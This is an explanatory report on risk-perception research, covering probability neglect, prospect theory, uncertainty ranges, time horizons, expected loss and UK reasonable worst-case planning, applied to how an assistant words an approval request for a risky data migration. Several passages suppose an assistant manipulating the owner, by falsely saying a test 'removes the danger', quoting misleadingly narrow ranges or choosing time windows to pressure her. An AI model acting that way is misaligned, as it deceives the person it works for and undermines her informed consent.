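Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. In another of the original experiments, people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. They preferred the money when either prize was certain, and the kiss when either was unlikely. *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments with large international samples, gave this choice to about 7,000 people and did not find the reversal. It did not repeat the shock experiment. *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* lists several later experiments in which feelings did influence risky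 choices, often choices between medicines. Emotion probably weakens the effect of probability in some settings, though not always as much as in the shock experiment.

The 143 students in *Too Worried to Judge* thought a friend with a warning sign was more likely to have high blood pressure than breast cancer. Yet they recommended the mammogram more strongly (7.3 on a scale from 1 to 8) than the low-salt diet (5.6). Severity and worry best explained their advice about cancer, while severity and estimated probability best explained their advice about blood pressure. But nearly everyone strongly recommended the mammogram, so those answers varied too little for probability to explain much.

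### Sunstein's argument

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on this research to explain why people and governments spend heavily on some tiny risks. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, uses that term for reacting to how bad an outcome is while hardly responding to how likely it is. His argument has five steps:

1. People often don't think about probability unless someone prompts them. Managers working through hypothetical risky decisions, for example, rarely ask for it.
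2. Even without strong emotion, people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities.
3. Strong emotion makes the worst case vivid and crowds out its probability, so that people neglect even large differences, as in the shock experiment.
4. However bad an outcome is, it isn't fully rational to treat a 1% chance of it as nearly the same as a 99% chance.
5. Frightened people therefore overpay for protection against vivid but improbable harms, and they demand laws that do the same.

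Sunstein claims that people give probability much less weight than they should when emotions are strong, not that they always ignore it. There is good evidence that people underweight probability. In a study described in *High Stakes Decision Making*, one group of respondents had exact probabilities for several risky business decisions, but fewer than 20% of them mentioned probability when they explained their thinking.

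The step about emotion has less support. Sunstein tested it by asking 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The students chose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more", and the mean answers were:

| Description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
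|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 | 173% |
| Vivid | $133 | $241 | 81% |

Payments rose less steeply in the vivid version, as he predicted, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. He calls the result suggestive. Neither version came close to the tenfold rise in payments that would match the tenfold rise in risk.

He also cites experiments in which probability had little or no effect on worry, even when it affected choice. People awaiting a painful shock became more agitated when they expected a stronger one, but the probability of getting it made no difference. Probabilities affected the prices people offered for risky investments but had little effect on how worried they felt. The owner may likewise be as worried by 1 in 10,000 as by 10 in 10,000 and still choose sensibly between the plans.

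### Treating small risks alike, or as zero

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, studied how people react to rare disasters such as a serious accident at a chemical plant. On average, people were willing to pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. The same was true for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Both of the owner's risks, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, fall within the second range.

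Each person in these comparisons saw only one probability. Kunreuther and colleagues explain the result by evaluability, meaning how easily someone can tell whether a figure is good or bad. A risk of 1 in 68,000 seems small, and so does 1 in 6,300, if there is nothing to compare it with. They found that people needed fairly rich context, including comparisons with other risks, to tell small probabilities apart. (Comparisons have problems of their own, which a later section covers.)

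Seeing plans A and B side by side should help the owner, but it may not be enough. In one study that Sunstein cites, more than 40% of respondents would pay the same for safety despite a large change in the risk, even after seeing both figures. In another, people would pay only 20% more to remove a risk of 12 in 100,000 than to remove a risk of 4 in 100,000. If the owner reacts the same way, she will see that plan B is safer but won't grasp that it is ten times safer.

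Some people go further and treat a small risk as zero. In a laboratory experiment on insurance, many people bid nothing for cover, while others bid far more than the expected loss once the probability passed a certain level. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes the same dismissal of small risks in some people who live near proposed nuclear waste sites, and in chemical firms before the 1984 Bhopal disaster. An average can hide this split. If half the owners in a survey would pay nothing for the backup test and the rest would pay £8,000, the average is £4,000, which looks reasonable but matches no owner's answer.

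Ignoring a tiny risk can be sensible. As Sunstein points out, people lack the information to weigh every small danger, and treating a very low probability as zero saves effort. The trouble comes when a threshold meets a severe harm or a repeated one. Told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% of people said they would not wear a seatbelt. (Stating such a risk over many trips is a possible remedy, which the next section discusses.)

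People also value eliminating a risk more than an equal reduction that leaves some risk, which researchers call the certainty effect. For example, a cut from 1% to zero appeals to them much more than a cut from 4% to 3%. The assistant could exploit this effect by falsely writing that the backup test "removes the danger".

### Overweighting and underweighting

Standard economic theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, replaces the probability with a decision weight. According to *Rediscovering Risk*, this weight captures how a person uses a stated probability when choosing. *Exaggerated Risk* explains that people generally overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones.

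In one of their original problems, Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people whether they would rather lose 5 for certain or take a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, the same probability as plan A's permanent loss. The average loss is the same for both options, but 83% chose the certain loss. People took more risks when the chance of losing was high. In another problem, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. Giving extra weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones would explain both choices, while a general dislike of large losses would explain only the first.

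In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to the choices of 25 graduate students. For losses, the weight w for a probability p was:

w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

This gives about 84 in 10,000 for plan A's 10 in 10,000, and about 17 in 10,000 for plan B's 1 in 10,000. An owner who followed the curve would act as if the test prevented 67 losses in 10,000 instead of 9, so £4,000 would seem cheap. She would also act as if plan A were five times as dangerous as plan B, when it is ten times as dangerous.

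These figures are only an illustration, because the students saw no probability below 1%. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people may either overweight or ignore a very unlikely event, so the curve can't predict which the owner will do. The pattern appears clearly when people name a price for a gamble, but less reliably when they choose between a gamble and a fixed sum, which is closer to what the owner does.

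All of this concerns risks that people read about. When people learn about a risk from experience, they tend to give rare events too little weight, a difference researchers call the description–experience gap. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (Nie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives vaccination as an example. Parents who read about a rare side effect may overestimate its probability, while doctors who have given many vaccinations without trouble may underestimate it.

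In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed that people can choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience. They gave students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read these figures, 64% took the certain loss. Others learned about the options by pressing two buttons as often as they liked and watching the results, and 28% of them took the certain loss.

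Small samples explain part of this. People usually try each option only 5 to 10 times, and someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. But Nie and colleagues note that the gap remains in experiments that remove this sampling error. In their own experiment with 60 students, those who had read small probabilities of winning (25% or less) could report them almost perfectly afterwards, so people can apparently know a probability and still give it the wrong weight.

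The owner may be influenced by both the description of a risk and her own experience of it. If she has already approved 50 jobs that each carried a 10 in 10,000 risk of permanent loss, there is a 95% chance that she has never seen a loss. By then the warning may look like a formality. The assistant can explain that she would expect 50 safe jobs even if the risk is exactly as stated, but it shouldn't make each warning more alarming.

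### Is dread a mistake?

Slovic argues that the public's idea of risk includes concerns that experts' death counts leave out, such as whether people chose a risk, whether they can control it, who bears it and whether anyone can undo the damage. He concludes that experts and the public must each "respect the insights and intelligence of the other". Sunstein calls this view "rival rationality" and partly accepts it. He agrees that pain and unfairness matter, but argues that probability neglect is a large part of why people fear shark attacks or terrorism far more than experts do.

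Both positions can be right, because a person's values are separate from her sensitivity to probability. Values can justify paying a lot to avoid a dreaded outcome, but they don't obviously explain why someone would pay nearly as much to avoid a 1% chance of it as a 99% chance. The shock group is Sunstein's best evidence of error, because its members presumably disliked shocks about equally whichever probability they saw.

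One reply is that fear is unpleasant in itself. Suppose people would pay a fixed amount to be free of worry, whatever the probability of a shock, plus an amount proportional to that probability. The median answers of $7 and $10 fit if people value freedom from worry at about $7 and avoiding a certain shock at about $3. On this reading, people would pay mainly to stop worrying, which isn't irrational. Sunstein accepts that fear is a real harm and can justify some spending to reduce it. But if the worry would fade once people understood how small the risk was, a clearer explanation would help them more than paying for protection.

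Studies of outrage lead to the same disagreement. In research by Peter Sandman and colleagues, people saw a greater threat from nuclear waste than from radon, a natural radioactive gas, when the risks were identical. Outrage affected perceived threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Slovic's supporters could fairly say that a company's waste is a wrong done to its neighbours and a natural gas isn't. But people in the nuclear waste scenario also responded in the same way to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million, which resentment of the company doesn't explain very well. Comparisons with normal risk levels reduced the effect of outrage to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold difference, so better information helped but left most of the reaction in place.

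The owner has good reasons to dread permanent loss more than its average cost alone would justify. She could recover from an outage but not from losing the business, and her staff would lose their jobs without having had a say. If she pays £4,000 for the test on those grounds, she is acting on her values. If she would pay the same to cut a risk from 10 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million, she is probably neglecting probability. An assistant that sees only her approval can't tell which is the case, so it shouldn't try to correct her dread. It can only make sure she has the facts she needs to weigh it.

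### Writing "permanent loss of all records"

The phrase "permanent loss of all records" is accurate, but an owner who knows little about databases may not realise what it involves. Extra detail would help her understand, though some details would only frighten her. A useful test is whether a detail would still matter to her decision if she were calm.

| Wording | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "Nobody can recover the records afterwards." | Separates this outcome from a long outage |
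| "This covers orders, customer details, stock lists and accounts." | Lets her check whether she has copies elsewhere |
| "It would cost about £2 million and close the business." | Gives her a loss to set against the £4,000 test |
| "Imagine unlocking the shop to find ten years of work gone." | A frightening picture, but no new fact |
| "A catastrophic, business-ending wipe-out." | The same severity in stronger words |

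The arsenic experiment shows how much vivid wording might matter. The vivid description told the students little they didn't already know about cancer, yet it raised the average payment from $130 to $188. That increase wasn't statistically significant either, but it was about half as large as the effect of multiplying the risk by ten. Even a single word may raise what people offer. In another experiment, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than against all causes, which include terrorism.

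Placement matters as well. Permanent loss is equally severe under both plans, so the assistant should describe it once and then give both counts. If it describes the ruined business only under plan A, the owner may not realise that plan B can end the same way. For example:

"Permanent loss means nobody can recover the orders, customer details, stock lists or accounts. It would cost about £2 million and close the business. If we migrate now, it happens in 10 of every 10,000 migrations like this one. Testing the backup first costs £4,000 and reduces that to 1 of every 10,000."

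The cost of the test belongs in the same passage because, as Sunstein notes, people pay more attention to probability when they can see what they would lose by neglecting it. Repeated reassurance is less useful. Sunstein cites evidence that people become more concerned about an unlikely danger when they discuss it, even if most of the discussion consists of trustworthy assurances that the danger is tiny.

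An assistant asking for approval can't justify leaving out permanent loss to avoid alarming the owner, because the owner has to weigh the danger. Sunstein offers some support for such omissions. He doubts that people always benefit from hearing about exceedingly improbable harms that they will not weigh properly, and he suggests that a government trying to calm the public may do better to change the subject than to stress how unlikely a danger is. Changing the subject might be justified for a government that has already assessed the risk and is trying to prevent a panic, but the assistant is asking the owner to make that assessment.

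The risk is also too large to leave out. Sunstein's example of a risk that an individual might reasonably ignore is 1 in 500,000, and plan A's risk is 500 times as large. If the table left out permanent loss, the test would seem to save the owner an average of £522 for her £4,000. When permanent loss is included, the average saving is £2,322, and the test also cuts her chance of losing the business by a factor of ten. An owner who saw only the first version might calmly choose plan A without having agreed to the risk that matters most.

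## Rough estimates, time horizons and repetition for rare catastrophes

Even when the assistant mentions permanent loss in its request, it can make the danger look larger or smaller without writing anything false. It can give the chance as an exact figure or a range, for one migration or ten years of them, and separately or as part of an average.

### Giving a range

A figure like "10 in 10,000" is usually an estimate, even though it looks like a measurement. Suppose it comes from the records of 10,000 past migrations, 10 of which destroyed everything. Because of chance, 10 losses are consistent with any true rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000 (a 95% confidence interval). Plan B's single loss is even weaker evidence, since it is consistent with any true rate from almost 0 to about 6 in 10,000.

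In the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) tell the agency's scientists to give both ends of such a range, a central estimate, and the probability that the true value lies inside the range. Without that probability, a reader can't tell whether the ends are likely limits or remote extremes. They also recommend using one or two significant figures and avoiding "about" and "up to", which people interpret differently. They use counts for the risk and percentages for the experts' certainty, to keep the two probabilities distinct. Some of this advice rests on judgement because experiments don't cover every point.

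For plan A, the assistant could write, "I estimate that 10 in 10,000 migrations like this one permanently destroy all the shop's records. I am 95% certain that the true figure is between 5 and 18 in 10,000." If it doubts that her shop resembles the shops in the records, it should widen the range or lower the certainty.

### What readers infer from the ends and the width

Readers differ in which values inside a range they think are most likely. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that more numerate people were more likely to imagine a rough bell curve, with the middle values the most probable. Others often seem to think every value is equally likely, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022). Giving a central estimate led more people to assume a bell curve, and simple graphs reduced the disagreement.

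Some readers focus on one end of a range. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* cites experiments by Johnson and Slovic in which a range made a risk seem larger than a single figure did, and people regarded the upper limit as the most reliable estimate. In *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017), people's motivations and worldviews also affected how they read ambiguous ranges, though less when the correct reading was clear. An anxious owner might therefore settle on 18 in 10,000, and one impatient to migrate might settle on 5.

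Giving only one end of a range is worse, because it sounds like advice. Teigen points out that "more than 100" students at a lecture suggests a crowd, while "less than 150" suggests empty seats. In the same way, "at least 5 in 10,000" would sound like a warning and "less than 18 in 10,000" like reassurance.

The width of a range affects how expert the writer seems. People generally find narrow ranges more informative, and less numerate readers tend to assume that a narrow range is also more likely to be right, when it is less likely. An assistant could exploit this by quoting a narrow range and leaving out the low probability that it is right. Replacing the range with a label such as "high uncertainty" has a different drawback. *Making sense of uncertainty* (Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that labels drew attention to uncertainty that people might otherwise miss, but some people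 gave the labels too much weight and made choices that conflicted with their own values.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

To find out, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, everyone read one statistic, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). Others read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The average ratings were:

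| Rating | Figure alone | Figure and range | Figure and verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In the third experiment, the range significantly reduced trust in the number only when it appeared without a central figure. The word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it also didn't make the number seem less certain.

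Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same when they gave 10,519 people in 12 countries a COVID-19 hospitalisation rate. They advise giving a range where possible and avoiding general statements such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure". Older studies of environmental risks had more mixed results. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

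But readers may keep trusting a number partly because they take little notice of the range. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave British adults a forecast of 591 deaths a day, and some of them also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Those who saw the range found the forecast no more uncertain than those who didn't. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling a range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. An owner could trust "10 in 10,000" completely without noticing that the true figure might be 18. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that it is reasonable for readers to lose some trust in a figure when they learn it is rough, so the assistant shouldn't choose its wording just to preserve trust. These experiments used statistics from officials and scientists, and people may react differently to an AI system.

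The assistant can draw attention to the width of the range by explaining how it affects the decision. Plan A's permanent losses cost £1,000 on average if their probability is 5 in 10,000, and £3,600 if it is 18 in 10,000.

### When no defensible number exists

Sometimes the assistant has almost no data for estimating a probability, perhaps because the database system came out last month. Hart and colleagues advise scientists in this position to state explicitly that they can't assess the probability, and to describe the sources of the uncertainty and any options for reducing it. Their scale uses "inconclusive", "cannot conclude" or "unknown" when the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

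A short record may at least give an upper limit. If the assistant knows of 50 migrations to the new system and all of them went well, the true loss rate could still be as high as 6 in 100, because at that rate a run of 50 safe migrations would happen about 5% of the time. That limit is 60 times plan A's usual risk, so "no known losses" would be badly misleading on its own. A better message would be:

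"I can't estimate the chance of permanent loss, because this system is only a month old. None of the 50 migrations I know of lost any records, but 50 is too few to rule out a loss rate as high as 6 in 100. Testing the backup first would show whether we could restore your records."

People tend to avoid options whose odds they don't know, so this message may make the owner more reluctant to approve. That doesn't justify inventing a figure, because if she refuses on the grounds that nobody knows the risk, she has understood her position.

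### One migration or ten years of them

So far the owner has been approving one migration. If her supplier requires one every month, she needs to know how the risk builds up. When each migration has a probability p of destroying the records, the chance that it leaves them intact is 1 − p. The chance that n migrations in a row all leave them intact is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one permanent loss is:

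1 − (1 − p)^n

Ten years of monthly migrations makes n = 120. For plan A, the result is 1 − 0.999^120, or about 11.3%. For plan B, it is 1 − 0.9999^120, or about 1.2%.

| Window | Plan A: chance of a permanent loss | Plan B: chance of a permanent loss | Cost of plan B's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One migration | 0.1% | 0.01% | £4,000 |
| One year | 1.2% | 0.12% | £48,000 |
| Ten years | 11.3% | 1.2% | £480,000 |

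The formula assumes that the migrations are independent and that p stays the same. Suppose instead that 1 in 1,000 shops has a hidden fault that destroys the records at the first migration, and the other 999 are safe. The risk is then 0.1% for the first migration and also 0.1% for all 120 together, because a shop that survives the first has no fault. Real risks probably lie between these extremes. Any error in p also affects the total, so a range of 5 to 18 in 10,000 per migration becomes roughly 6% to 19% over ten years.

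The best-known experiment on longer time horizons is reported in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978). Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that 1 in 3.5 million car trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 40,000 trips, or about 50 years of driving, these chances rise to about 1% and 33%. They showed either the single-trip or the lifetime figures to 79 people, mostly students. In the single-trip group, 10% expected the information to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. A law requiring belts or air bags had the support of 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group.

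The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the window, because each group also read an argument. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group that they were "quite important". It also measured what people expected to do, not what they did. (The 90% who reportedly wouldn't wear a seatbelt at the single-trip risk, mentioned in the previous section, probably come from this study. If so, they had only said that the figures wouldn't change their habits.)

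Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, tested lifetime-risk figures in television and radio seat-belt messages with 285 people. In the groups given these figures, 11% to 31% later reported wearing seat belts more often, compared with 9% of those who saw a seat-belt message without the figures and 6% of those who saw no message. But 14% of people who saw a film about drunk driving also reported an increase, and most people in every group reported no change.

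A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so a homeowner has a 26% chance of experiencing at least one in 30 years if the years are independent. The name can wrongly suggest that the next flood is a century away. The seat-belt results suggest that the 30-year figure would worry people more than the annual one, but they are only indirect evidence about floods.

### When a longer window informs and when it manipulates

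A longer time window is informative when it matches the decision. *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids* (Trevena, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) describes a breast screening leaflet that gave the rate of over-detection, meaning finding cancers that would never have caused harm, as 19 per 1,000 women over 20 years. The long window suits this choice because women return for screening many times. If the owner is giving standing permission for monthly migrations, she needs the ten-year figure for the same reason. Without it, she could approve 120 tiny risks one at a time without learning that together they carried an 11.3% chance of closing her business.

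If she is approving a single migration and plans no more, the ten-year figure does not apply to her decision. It is also misleading to give the risk over ten years but the cost of only one test. "Testing the backup cuts your ten-year risk from 11.3% to 1.2% for £4,000" does this, because achieving that reduction requires ten years of tests, which cost £480,000.

The radio script that Schwalm and Slovic tested shows how easily a long time window can be used to pressure people. The announcer says that one in three listeners will suffer a serious injury, warns of the moment "when the odds say your time is up", and then tells three drivers "It's going to happen". But no single driver is certain to have an accident, and safe trips don't make one more likely. If the owner has completed 60 monthly migrations without a loss and the formula's assumptions hold, the chance of a loss in the next 60 is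 still 5.8%, and the next migration is no riskier than the first.

An assistant that chose a new time window for each request could make any plan look safe or dangerous. It should follow a fixed rule, such as always giving the risk of a single job and adding the total across all repetitions when the owner expects to repeat it. The total should cover both plans and all their costs.

### What the average hides

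The assistant could also try to settle the matter with one figure, the expected loss. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its cost gives:

| Contribution to the expected loss | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Short outage | £210 | £114 |
| Long outage | £540 | £114 |
| Permanent loss | £2,000 | £200 |
| Backup test | none | £4,000 |
| **Total** | **£2,750** | **£4,428** |

Plan A is £1,678 cheaper on average but has ten times the chance of ruin. Permanent loss accounts for 73% of plan A's expected loss of £2,750, but an owner who sees only the total can't tell. No shop loses £2,750 under plan A, since most lose nothing and a few lose everything. A plan that caused a £3,000 outage in about 92% of migrations and never destroyed a record would have the same expected loss.

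The ranking is also less secure than it looks. If the test always prevents nine in ten permanent losses and the outage figures stay the same, plan B becomes cheaper on average once plan A's risk exceeds about 19 in 10,000, just above the range of 5 to 18.

An average is most useful to someone who can repeat the gamble and absorb the losses. A company with thousands of shops could sensibly skip the tests, because the shops that migrated safely would cover the losses from those that didn't. The owner has only one shop, so if it closes, she can't make up the loss on later migrations.

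She may therefore reasonably count ruin as worse than the money she would lose. Plan B saves £522 on average by avoiding outages, so the remaining £3,478 of the test's cost pays for lowering the chance of ruin by 9 in 10,000. That is worth it for anyone who would mind losing the business at least as much as losing about £3.9 million in cash. This is nearly twice the £2 million in the table, but an owner whose family lives off the shop could easily mind that much.

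People don't always protect themselves against rare losses they couldn't bear, although traditional economic theories of insurance assume that they want to. In a farm-management game that Slovic and colleagues describe, players could insure against five hazards with the same expected loss and the same $500 premium. Only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have lost them the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. This was only a game, but it suggests that an owner may need to see the chance of ruin listed separately before she gives it much thought.

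The argument about ruin has limits. An owner who refused any chance of losing the business could never open the shop, since a fire or a lawsuit might close it too. Her reasons for choosing plan B once also may not justify choosing it 120 times. Paying £4,000 once may be prudent, but paying it every month would cost £48,000 a year, which could be more likely to put a small shop out of business than the migrations are.

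The assistant can avoid hiding the tail by averaging only the losses that the shop could survive:

"Outages cost £750 on average if we migrate now. If we test the backup first, outages and the test together cost £4,228 on average. These averages leave out permanent loss, which would close the business. Permanent loss happens in 10 of every 10,000 migrations like this one if we migrate now, and in 1 of every 10,000 if we test first."

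## Reasonable worst-case scenarios in UK government risk planning

The shop owner's table lists four outcomes, but a real migration could go wrong in hundreds of ways, so the assistant has to choose which bad outcomes to show her. If the worst one it shows is a long outage, she may approve a plan without knowing that it could close her business. But if it describes the worst outcome anyone could imagine, every plan will look reckless, including doing nothing.

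The UK government uses reasonable worst-case scenarios to prepare for hazards such as floods, power cuts and pandemics. Each scenario describes the worst plausible form of a hazard, after planners have excluded highly unlikely forms.

### The National Risk Register

The UK government assesses the most serious risks to the country in its internal National Security Risk Assessment. The latest public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

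The UK government published the first National Risk Register in 2008. A House of Lords committee complained in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that unnecessary secrecy kept local planners and businesses from the information they needed. According to the Emergency Planning College, which trains emergency planners, the 2023 edition was the first to match the structure and content of the classified assessment, including its scenarios.

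The register provides a method for choosing which outcome to describe. But it is written for professionals, and the government directs households to a separate website, so the register provides no evidence that lay readers understand the description.

### From hazard to score

The department that owns a risk first writes the scenario, with help from experts and other departments. It aims for a scenario between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Expert groups then review the draft. These groups cover subjects such as cyber attacks, natural hazards and behavioural science, according to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Departments fill in the likelihood and impact only after everyone has agreed on the scenario.

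This order matters because the likelihood is assessed for the scenario, not for the hazard in general. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines it as the chance of the scenario occurring at least once in the assessment period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, which can change faster. The table shows the current likelihood scale, with examples from the shop.

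| Score | Chance of the scenario | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Permanent loss in one migration, under either plan (0.1% or 0.01%) |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Permanent loss in five years of monthly migrations under plan B (0.6%) |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Short outage in one migration under plan B (3.8%) |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Permanent loss in five years of monthly migrations under plan A (5.8%) |
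| 5 | Above 25% | Short outage in five years of monthly migrations under plan A (99%) |

The bands work for sorting dozens of national risks, but they are too coarse to help the owner choose between plan A (migrate now) and plan B (test the backup first). Permanent loss in a single migration gets the same label under both plans, as it does with the climate panel's probability words.

Departments score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) across seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Sir John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that the average score across the categories was not meaningful. A scenario that scored 5 for economic damage and 1 for everything else would average only 1.6. The 2026 guide should reduce this problem because the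 most severe consequences drive the overall score.

Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies also challenge the assessments, partly to prevent groupthink. Finally, the government plots each scenario as a dot on a matrix of likelihood against impact. In the 2023 edition, the individual risk summaries included lines extending from each dot to show how uncertain the scores were.

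### The pandemic entry

The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, the entry in the 2023 register, shows what a finished scenario looks like. It describes a respiratory disease that spreads through a population with little immunity. Half the population falls ill, 4% of those people need hospital care, and 2.5% of them die. For a population of about 67 million, the arithmetic is:

- 67 million × 0.5 = 33.5 million people fall ill.
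- 33.5 million × 0.04 = 1.34 million people need hospital care.
- 33.5 million × 0.025 ≈ 840,000 people die.

In the pandemic scenario, the emergency lasts at least nine months and may come in several waves. The scenario is "unmitigated", meaning the planners did not assume that people would change their behaviour or that government measures would slow the disease. The 2026 guide gives a pandemic the top impact score and a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years. It still assumes that half the population falls ill, but notes that the true share could be higher or lower.

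Planners need this much detail to decide how many hospital beds to find and how much protective equipment to store. Neither a warning that a pandemic could be very serious nor a list of every possible pandemic would help them do that. But the precise totals depend on rough assumptions. If 3% of patients died instead of 2.5%, the scenario would have about a million deaths.

### Misreading the scenario as a forecast

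In its press release for the 2026 edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool that is "not intended to be a prediction". The UK Health Security Agency also uses reasonable worst-case scenarios in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), with a similar warning.

These warnings are easy to miss. When the 2023 register came out, the news article *UK warns '25 per cent' chance of 'catastrophic' pandemic* (Walters, 2023) reported a 25% chance within five years, with nearly a million deaths in the headline. The register gave "up to 840,000" deaths and a likelihood range of 5% to 25%. Even the UK government later used the language of forecasting, writing in a policy paper on pandemics that the scenario "projects" 840,000 deaths.

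People who read the scenario as a forecast may also judge it unfairly afterwards. If the next pandemic kills 50,000 people, the planners may look alarmist, although they had assumed that nobody would slow the disease. Likewise, if the shop's migration goes well, the owner may decide that the assistant exaggerated, and pay less attention to its next warning.

### Misreading the scenario as an upper limit

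Readers can also mistake a reasonable worst case for the worst that can happen. The 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses. It gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths for influenza and "up to 100 fatalities" for emerging diseases. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19, more than 1,600 times the figure for emerging diseases. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, the committee's chair put the toll at about 211,000.

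The phrase "up to" makes this mistake more likely because it makes the size of one scenario sound like a maximum. "A scenario with about 100 deaths" would also have been a poor guide, but it would not have implied that more than 100 deaths were impossible.

The toll did fall within the range for influenza, so planners had considered a disaster of that size, though for a different disease. But having a severe scenario did not guarantee a quick response. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, found that all four UK governments knew in early 2020 of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of the population would be infected. She nevertheless called February a "lost month", and attributed this partly to the governments' reliance on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. A decision-maker who knows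 the worst case can still misjudge how urgent it is if she wrongly believes that someone has already dealt with it. The owner could make the same mistake if the assistant says that "a backup exists" but not that it is untested.

### One scenario for each risk

In its first report, the inquiry criticised the government for relying too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, lists this among five failings. Another was that planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease rather than preventing its spread. The two are connected, because a scenario in which the disease infects half the country whatever anyone does gives planners little reason to build up testing or quarantine, so they prepare for the sick and the dead instead.

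Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the Lords committee that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would take the form of influenza. Yet in 2016 officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus. Questions about quarantine and protective equipment came up in that exercise and again in 2020. Despite the exercise, the government prepared mainly for influenza.

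The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* recommends that governments assess a wider range of scenarios and stop relying on single reasonable worst cases. The main objection is that every extra scenario takes time and money, and a hospital can't prepare fully for all of them. As a compromise, the register adds a scenario when the effects or the necessary preparations would be substantially different, as with floods from the sea, from rivers and from heavy rain. The 2023 pandemic entry also mentions variations with other kinds of disease, including a new coronavirus.

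This is a good rule for the assistant because the owner would prepare differently for a long outage and a permanent loss, even though both begin with a failed migration. She could get through an outage by taking orders on paper, but she would need a working copy of the records to recover from a permanent loss. If the assistant described only the permanent loss, she might not think to buy an order book.

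### Extreme and linked risks

The Lords committee concluded in 2021 that the government's assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". The matrix was one reason for this bias. Dr Piers Millett, who gave evidence on biological risks, said it was easy to focus on likelihood and forget that some very rare events are too harmful to ignore. The committee also noted that likelihood estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for malicious risks. An error that large can move a scenario one or two columns across the current matrix, so its position may look far more certain than it is.

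The assessment period made this worse because the government considered only the next two years at the time. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said that such a short outlook gives "the wrong answer". The government has since extended the period to five years for non-malicious risks.

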